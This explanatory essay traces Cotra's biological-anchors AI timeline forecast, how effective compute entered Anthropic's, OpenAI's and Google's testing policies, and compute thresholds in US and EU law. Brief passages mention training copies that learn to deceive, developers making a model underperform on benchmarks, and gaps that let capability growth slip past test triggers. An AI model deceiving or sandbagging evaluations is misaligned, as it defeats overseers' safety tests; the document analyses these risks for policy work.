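Cotra revised her forecast mainly because she had lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon produce models that could do the rest. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, because public code is plentiful and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. A biology paper, by comparison, leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly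 the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

She also corrected her figure for computing per dollar in 2020, which had been almost ten times too low, an error equal to two or three years of growth at the rates above. She now expected profits from early AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied.

In 2022, however, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Cotra treated this as a reason for later dates, since her method takes the model's size from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. Some readers found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should postpone transformative AI. The reasoning holds if the model must be as large as a brain, but only the analogy with biology supports that assumption.

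### What the common scale shows and leaves out

Cotra used FLOP to compare neural networks with brains and evolution. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than evolution used in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra used AlphaStar's success to argue that evolution's total is probably more than enough. The comparison also implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong.

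The scale counts only the model's own computing. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the formula has no term for simulating the model's learning environment. The scale also leaves out how long companies would take to deploy a trained model. Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, such as new laws. An early reader objected that governments had restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and that chip factories are few, expensive and easy to control. A 20-year regulatory delay would matter more than most of the report's inputs.

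A FLOP count also doesn't measure what a system would try to do. In one of Cotra's sketches of long-horizon training, many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. This is meant to recreate the pressures that made humans intelligent, and her examples include the advantage of being able to "deceive and defeat enemies". The formula gives the same total whether the copies learn to cooperate or to deceive. That difference hardly affects a forecast of dates, but it might matter more for safety than the date does.

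### Does biology constrain AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the computing an AI needs depends on what its designers know. The amount a brain uses is therefore of little help in estimating what a machine that works differently would need, and a new method could make the old requirement irrelevant.

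Karnofsky replied that the report was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Cotra claimed that training on evolution's scale or a smaller one would probably work, not that researchers would copy evolution, so a method that needed less compute would only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky's essay answered that if people are likely to find better methods first, a distribution centred on 2050 is too late.

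In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. Neither result tests the anchors themselves. Steady growth in computing does not show that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right requirement, and nobody can check that figure until a transformative model exists.

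### Wide ranges and a narrow answer

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution for the training requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. A range that wide seems to allow almost any date. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman dislikes averaging such different estimates and prefers a single model with two levels of training. One level corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime, and the other to evolution or to researchers' search for better designs.

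Exponential growth limits how much the wide range of estimates affects the forecast date. At 1.3 doublings a year, a thousandfold error in the horizon length moves the date by less than eight years. Astral Codex Ten adds that the anchors that require the least and the most compute largely offset each other, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

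The dates still depended heavily on the inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2040 and a 45 percent probability for 2036 under Cotra's aggressive assumptions, and a median of 2090 and a 2 percent probability under her conservative ones. Even so, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, thought the forecast was too confident, because Cotra had used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for core inputs such as chip prices and algorithmic progress. That objection has held up best, because the largest known error was in one of those single values.

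### How the inputs fared

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that label photographs. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computing than the 2012 program AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the computing required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, or roughly 30 percent more efficiency a year, because researchers can aim directly at a photo-labelling score but not at a model nobody has built yet.

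Algorithmic progress was actually about 200 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, which relies on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but she had left out the growing length of training runs. Together, these three factors multiplied the computing used in the largest runs by about 3.6 each year. Better algorithms tripled what developers could do with that computing each year, for a total annual growth factor of about 10.7. With Cotra's 30 percent for algorithmic progress, the total would have been about 4.7. Over five years, the difference in algorithmic progress alone compounds to a factor of about 65.

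Cotra had expected progress on a hard, open-ended task to be slower than on a benchmark, but later research found that efficiency improves faster where there is more left to improve. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned early on that the algorithmic part of the forecast rested on a single paper about photo labelling, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on chips continuing to get cheaper.

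When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a related model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030. This suggests that Cotra's framework was better than the date she forecast with it, although the faulty input is easier to find in hindsight. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the horizon length shifts the forecast by only about three years, so much of the argument over anchors now matters less than the growth rates.

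### What later measurement took over

The report's separate trends became a research programme. Epoch AI explained the method in *Grokking bioanchors* and went on to measure quantities that the report had estimated. Epoch's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives willingness to spend as one reason for studying what training runs cost. Epoch took up the framework by name and then collected data on one of its inputs, which is good evidence of the report's influence. Davidson's model kept the framework and added the effect of AI speeding up the research behind its own progress. Effective compute, which AI companies later used in their safety policies, combines the same trends.

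Effective horizon length describes how a model gets feedback during training. Testers cannot determine it from a finished system, and it did not become a standard test. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a finished system can complete. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with introducing "time horizons" and uses METR's results to rule out the short-horizon anchor. The results don't rule it out, because a model trained with quick feedback may still learn to finish long tasks. Cotra herself listed this as a reason to expect shorter effective horizons.

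The personal links are close, but influence may have gone both ways. The report grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei had worked on OpenAI's 2018 compute count, so he may have influenced Cotra's choice of unit more than she influenced Anthropic's later policies. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR. Cotra joined METR only after it had introduced the time horizon, so her move cannot explain that measure.

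## Effective compute in the safety policies of AI companies

Cotra forecast the growth of computing and the improvement of algorithms separately. Effective compute combines the two in one number, the factor by which a baseline model's training compute would have to grow to match the new model's performance. If a company trains a model with twice the FLOP and an algorithm twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold, although its FLOP count only doubles.

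The measurements behind effective compute came from research on the pace of AI progress. Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which Cotra had used, implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI later estimated the equivalent rate for language models. These rates describe the whole field, so to judge a single new model, a company has to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it.

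Anthropic (2023) used effective compute in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. The company defined "scaling" as any broad increase in a system's capabilities, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so a FLOP count alone would have missed the algorithmic improvements. Anthropic followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now METR, were then developing. Christiano may have brought the idea of combining compute and algorithms from his discussions with Cotra, but Anthropic could easily have come up with it independently, since Amodei was one of its founders.

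### Reading the number off a scaling curve

Anthropic first defined effective compute roughly, as the compute that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 more exactly defines an increase by a factor of K as an improvement in a pretrained model, on relevant tasks, equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times its training compute. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training is the work that follows, such as fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers.

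To find K, a company needs a scaling curve, which shows how performance improves as the baseline method gets more compute. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using the loss on a test set, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In a simple scaling law the loss L falls with training compute C as

L = A × C^(−b),

where A and b are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of smaller models. If the baseline model has a loss of L₀ and the new model a loss of L₁, the increase in effective compute is

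K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/b).

In a hypothetical example, the baseline model used 10²⁴ FLOP and has a loss of 2.00, and b is 0.05. A new model uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a better method, and its loss is 1.866. The ratio of the losses is about 1.072, and raising that to the power of 1/b, or 20, gives a fourfold increase in effective compute. The extra FLOP account for a factor of two, so the better method must account for the other two.

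The power of 20 also magnifies errors in b. If the true value of b were 0.04, the same two losses would imply a 5.7-fold increase, and if it were 0.06, a 3.2-fold increase. A company that has promised to run safety tests after a fourfold increase would have to run them only in the first case. Real curves also flatten out towards a loss that no model can beat, and researchers have to estimate that floor too, which adds more uncertainty.

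### Testing at multiples of two, four and six

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models, because thorough tests for dangerous abilities take time and a model could reach a dangerous level between rounds. It promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the level that worried it.

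Suppose a model would become dangerous at 120 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, tests would trigger a warning from 20 units upwards. A model tested at 19 units would not trigger it. With a fourfold interval between tests, the next test would come at 76 units and trigger the warning, and effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.6 before reaching the danger level. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during evaluation. It did not explain why it chose a factor of four for the interval rather than three or five, though it suggested that higher levels of risk might require tests at every doubling.

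OpenAI used a doubling of effective compute as a trigger for testing from the start. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, it promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was a "&gt;2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It did not define effective compute or explain why it chose 2x. The separate mention of breakthroughs is odd, because effective compute is already supposed to include algorithmic improvements. OpenAI may have doubted that the measure would register a breakthrough quickly, or may have wanted a second safeguard. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes a summary in which OpenAI promised tests at every doubling during training runs, and warns that a company can treat such requirements as boxes to tick, which removes their safety value.

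Google DeepMind had the longest interval between tests. In the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. It defined the term more broadly than Anthropic did, as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute. A footnote equates a sixfold increase with a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training compute grows with the product of model size and data, so a developer who uses six times the compute and increases both in the same proportion gets a model √6, or about 2.4, times as large, which is close to the upper figure. If part of the sixfold increase comes from better algorithms, the model grows by less.

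Google also set its safety buffer at six times. In the example above, if a model triggered no warning at 19 units, evaluators would next test it at 114, just short of the danger level of 120. They would have almost no time to react unless they had made the tests more sensitive than the framework required.

| Date | Company | Increase in effective compute that calls for tests | Calendar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
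| September 2023 | Anthropic | 4x | Every 3 months |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None |
| May 2024 | Google | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | 4x | Every 6 months of post-training gains |

If a company's next model has 64 times the effective compute of the last one it tested, the company would have to run six rounds of tests under a rule that requires testing at every doubling, three under a fourfold rule and two under a sixfold rule.

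The companies read one another's policies. Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's and thanks METR for its expertise. Its sixfold interval may come from Anthropic's sixfold buffer, although the two numbers serve different purposes. Naver, a South Korean internet company, offers clearer evidence of copying. According to its policy, which METR quotes, Naver tests its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has "increased six times". Google's policy has the same combination of six times and three months, but a sixfold increase in performance has no clear meaning. In the loss example, four times the effective compute lowered the loss by less than 7 percent. Naver seems to have copied the number without its unit, effective compute.

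### What the calendar was for

The calendar rules covered progress that the multiples would miss. Developers can improve a finished model without another pretraining run by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or giving it tools. In 2024 Anthropic said it counted such gains in months because it had no more precise metric for them.

By then, Anthropic had extended its limit from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams test more often but left them less able to test thoroughly and improve their methods. According to METR, Microsoft also promised an initial check at least every six months for gains from fine-tuning and tools.

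Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the change allowed a model to exceed the old sixfold buffer without new tests. Elsewhere in its policy, the company guesses that post-training improvements triple effective compute each year, which means multiplying it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. At that rate, a model that stayed just inside both limits could gain about 5.3-fold in effective compute without new tests under the 2023 rules, and 6.9-fold under the 2024 rules. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to specify exactly how large a buffer should be.

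The time limit probably mattered more than the effective-compute multiple under ordinary conditions. By the growth rates that Anthropic later took from Epoch, the effective compute of leading models rose about 12-fold a year, excluding gains from post-training. At that rate, effective compute doubles in 3.4 months, quadruples in nearly seven and grows sixfold in almost nine. A company whose effective compute grew at that average pace would therefore nearly always reach a three-month limit first. The multiple was useful mainly for unusually large training runs, when a model could improve a great deal within one quarter.

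### A thousandfold in a year

Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to stop training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) barred Anthropic from training another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". The rule relied on effective compute to determine which of two models was more capable, so an error of 20 percent could decide whether training paused.

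The most ambitious use of effective compute was in Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it described as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". To make this precise, Anthropic asked whether the effective compute of the world's most capable model had risen, or would rise, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. A model that reached the threshold would need, at a minimum, security able to stop states from stealing it.

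A footnote gives the average year. Training compute for the leading models grew by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms for language models were worth a further 2.8, and improvements after training were worth a further 3:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

Fitting two years of 35-fold growth into one would increase effective compute 1,225-fold (35²), which Anthropic rounds to "~1000x". The rounding matters little, because at 35-fold a year the difference is about three weeks of progress.

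This is the strongest documented case of a forecasting measurement entering a safety policy. Anthropic links the first two factors to pages by Epoch. The link for 4.2 leads to an appendix of detailed results, while the page's URL gives the headline finding of four to five times a year, so somebody at Anthropic had looked past the headline for the exact figure. The citations are unlikely to be an afterthought, because the threshold's value depends on the cited figures.

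Anthropic borrowed the method as well as the numbers. Like Cotra, who combined trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, it multiplied separate trends to get an overall growth rate. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 came to about 1.3 doublings a year, while Anthropic's figure of 35-fold growth equals 5.1. Most of the difference comes from faster growth in compute and algorithms than she had assumed, but 1.6 of the doublings come from the estimate for post-training, which was not among her trends.

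That estimate is also the weakest part of the calculation, because Anthropic calls it informal and cites no source for it. The threshold covers two years of progress, so the yearly factor of 3 is squared and multiplies the total by 9. With a factor of 2, the threshold would be about 550, and with a factor of 4, about 2,200. The test is safer stated in words, as two years of progress in one, than as a number. If Anthropic overestimated past and present post-training gains by the same proportion, the comparison could still be correct, but a fixed threshold of 1,000 would be wrong.

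The combined figure also doesn't show how much researchers would have to speed up. AI that writes better training code does not immediately increase chip production. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, algorithms and post-training together would have to improve almost 300-fold in a year to reach the total, compared with their previous rate of 8.4-fold. Measured in doublings, that is about 2.7 times the usual pace. In 2024 Google had described one of its thresholds as AI that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The two companies were worried about a similar acceleration, even though their figures, "1000x" and "3X", look very different.

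### One number for several kinds of progress

Anthropic acknowledged that tracking effective compute was "an open research question" and said it might replace the concept. It had planned to measure performance on a weighted mixture of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. The weights matter because a new method seldom improves performance equally on every task. For example, a model might match an eightfold increase in compute on coding but only a twofold increase on science. If the two count equally, the average on a logarithmic scale is fourfold, which is enough to require the tests. If science counts for three quarters, the average is 2.8-fold, and the tests are not required. A model could also improve sharply at one dangerous skill while the average barely changed.

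Differences between tasks affect the forecasts in the same way. If Anthropic had used the 1.7-fold rate for photo labelling instead of Epoch's 2.8-fold rate for language models, its threshold would have been about 450, not 1,225. Epoch's task was closer to what Anthropic builds, and the threefold annual rate that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 supports Epoch's estimate. But even an accurate average for the field can't be used to determine how much a particular new method has improved a particular model.

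Differences in scale are harder to deal with, because the simple calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Some improvements make the scaling curve steeper, so the saving grows with the model. Suppose an old and a new method give the same loss at some starting amount of compute, but the scaling exponent b is 0.05 for the old one and 0.06 for the new. The new method then multiplies effective compute by 1.6 at ten times the starting compute and by 4 at a thousand times, so no single figure describes its efficiency. A team that measures the gain on small models and applies it to a large one will underestimate the large model's effective compute, which is a worse error for a safety rule than overestimating it.

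The baseline also becomes less informative. After several years of improvements, matching a new model by the old method might take more compute than anyone has ever used. The company then has to extend the old curve far beyond its data to describe a model that nobody will train.

Gains from post-training are the hardest to express as effective compute. In one part of its 2025 policy, Anthropic counted these gains in months because it had no suitable metric. In another part, it converted them into a factor of three a year and multiplied that by the other factors. A rough guess may be enough to describe a dramatic acceleration but too imprecise for scheduling tests. Still, checking whether the world had reached a thousandfold increase would have required the metric Anthropic lacked.

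The problem grew with reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, and that the company was therefore releasing better models more often. Part of the improvement comes from inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers, because the same model can do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer. Anthropic's definition of effective compute refers to a pretrained model's performance, so it leaves out both the reasoning training and the extra inference compute. A company could therefore release a much more capable system without increasing effective compute under that definition.

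These limitations don't make raw FLOP a better guide to ability. Like effective compute, a FLOP count misses gains from post-training and inference, and it also misses the better algorithms that effective compute registers. A distilled model, a small model trained on the answers of a large one, may need little training compute and still perform very well. Adding up its training operations would miss that ability, which would show up in a measure of effective compute based on performance. The advantage of counting FLOP is that two people should get nearly the same answer.

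### Back to judging performance

By the end of 2025, two of the three companies had dropped the effective compute multiple. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tests every release or update that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI's examples, quoted by METR, include every frontier model meant for outside users and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. For AI that improves itself, the 2023 framework gave a twofold gain in compute efficiency as an example of what such an AI might discover. OpenAI now refers instead to the time between model generations, such as the step from o1 to o3.

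Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or "material increases in performance" that might undermine the case for releasing it. To decide whether it does, Google looks at the model's origins, size, type of input and general benchmark scores, usually at the end of a post-training run. Google still sets its alert thresholds early enough to warn of a critical level before the next full assessment, but it no longer states the size of this buffer. It may test more often if progress speeds up.

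Anthropic kept its fourfold rule longest, until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still follows a schedule, publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In place of the fourfold rule, it adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

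The companies lost less precision than this suggests. They had been inferring effective compute from performance all along, so looking at performance directly removed an uncertain step. Outsiders could not have verified the old rule anyway, because they would have needed the baseline scaling curve and the weights for each dataset, which Anthropic's policy did not include. But a fixed multiple did constrain the company's own staff. Someone inside Anthropic could point to a fourfold increase and say that tests were due, even if a release was already late. That person would have a weaker argument when the threshold is "significantly more capable".

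Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way of complying with the AI Act, are expected to run light tests at suitable trigger points. The examples of trigger points that METR quotes include time, training compute and inference compute, listed separately, but not effective compute.

Anthropic's current policy still uses effective compute as an illustration. Its threshold for automated research refers to doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and a footnote explains what doubling means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it something like 81-fold. This is the earlier calculation with rounder numbers and without the factor for post-training. The result is much smaller than the 1,000-fold figure in the previous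 policy, although both represent two years of progress in one.

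## Training compute thresholds in American and European law

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided how often to test their models, they adjusted training compute to account for better algorithms. Governments have used the unadjusted number of operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. The EU, California and New York later adopted thresholds too. All of these thresholds depend on the developer's estimate of training compute.

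### Estimating a model's training compute

A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

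Training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶. The developer would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 × 10¹² tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

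A second, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve, usually 20 to 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would finish the example above in about 64 days. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both results and take the geometric mean. A gap of that size matters only near a threshold, as when one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.1 × 10²⁵.

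A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the parameter count N should include only those. If a model has 10¹² parameters but uses 4 × 10¹⁰ per token, training it on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Counting every parameter would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Reporting duties in the United States

Reports under Executive Order 14110 had to cover current and planned training runs, how companies protected a model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations rather than 10²⁶. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler argue that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model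 above 10²⁶. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reporting into effect, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have gone further, requiring developers of covered models to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside audits. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

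Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold but mainly requires disclosure. Anyone who releases a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

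New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that met thresholds of both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

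### The European presumption

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one helps decide whether a developer's model counts as general-purpose, which would require the developer to document it and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, and the test is not absolute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which falls just short because it used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

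The higher threshold is for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the current text of the law, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and its duties include securing the model against cyberattack.

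The Act accounts for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as the quality of its training data and how many businesses use it.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act* timeline). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

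| Measure | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 10²³ (guidance) | Documentation, copyright policy | In force |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
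| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, plus $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public report, incident reports; a safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

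Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found no justification for either number in any of the policies that use them (*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, 2024). She also wrote that it was "very hard to trace" how such thresholds had spread so quickly.

The EU has stated why it set a compute threshold, but not how it calculated the number. The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, recounts that lawmakers responded to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models during the negotiations by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which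 at the time came from a handful of companies.

GPT-4 probably influenced the choice of threshold, but this is an inference. The law journal article estimates that 10²⁶ operations is about five times what GPT-4's training took, which puts GPT-4 near 2 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold, 10²⁵, is the nearest power of ten below that, and the American threshold, 10²⁶, is the nearest above. Even Erben and colleagues, who worked closely with the Commission's AI Office, say only that 10²⁵ was "likely" meant to capture the leading models at the time of drafting.

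*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals to set the threshold above the training compute of any system already in use, at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, so that it would apply only to future models. The American executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ fits these proposals, but the match is weak evidence that policy papers influenced it. An official who wanted a round number just above GPT-4's training compute would have arrived at 10²⁶ without reading any of them.

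The evidence that California borrowed from the order is much better. Both of its bills repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", although a drafter can count compute without mentioning integer operations, as the EU's text does.

It is less clear whether the order also influenced the EU. Hooker thinks it probably did, and cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the "signaling power" of the order's initial values. The timing makes this possible, since the order came out on 30 October 2023 and EU negotiators reached their final agreement in December. But they set their threshold ten times lower and attached heavier duties to it, so they could have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the order but not the number.

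Forecasters' involvement is easier to document after the law was written. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Lennart Heim are two of the 2025 study's four authors, and the study relies on Epoch's data about the growth of training runs. People who measure compute trends have therefore advised the EU on how to apply and update its threshold, but this does not show that they helped choose it.

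### Why the laws count raw operations

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that the threshold should change to reflect algorithmic improvements, among other things. So the Act leaves algorithms out of the measure and lets the Commission change the threshold. The American order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar task.

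Heim and Koessler explain why effective compute would make a poor legal test. Researchers disagree about which performance measure it should use and when in development to take it. A company can calculate effective compute only after it has trained a model, and publishing the result could reveal its algorithmic advances to competitors. If the measure relies on benchmark scores, a developer could also deliberately make its model underperform. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but advise regulators against it for now. Their paper appeared in 2024, after the order and the EU agreement, so although its reasons for the choice are good, they may not have been the drafters' reasons.

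Because the threshold leaves out algorithms, it is difficult to say whether it should rise or fall. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is four doublings, or a factor of 16, over the three years since the EU agreement. The EU would therefore have had to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. But the compute used in large training runs has also grown about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years, so keeping the threshold to only the leading models would have meant raising it to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the lower figure.

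The Act seems to favour the second. Heim and Koessler point out that it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which change over time. The Commission must also keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". But the first reason the Act lists for changing the threshold is algorithmic improvement, which on its own would justify lowering it if the aim is to track a fixed level of danger. The Act also lists "increased hardware efficiency", which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more developers reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not change what a model trained with that much can do.

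### First filter or false comfort

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, much as the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Compute is known before training begins, and reducing it to evade the threshold usually makes the model worse. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶.

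Hooker thinks the link between compute and risk is too weak and too changeable even for this. She notes that two models with the same FLOP count get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. Smaller models also keep overtaking larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years, and Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

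Comparing the models by parameter count exaggerates the gap in training compute. Falcon 180B has more than 20 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Falcon still performed worse, which supports Hooker's argument that data and technique can outweigh compute. But both models are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example is weak evidence about whether the threshold identifies the most capable models of a given year.

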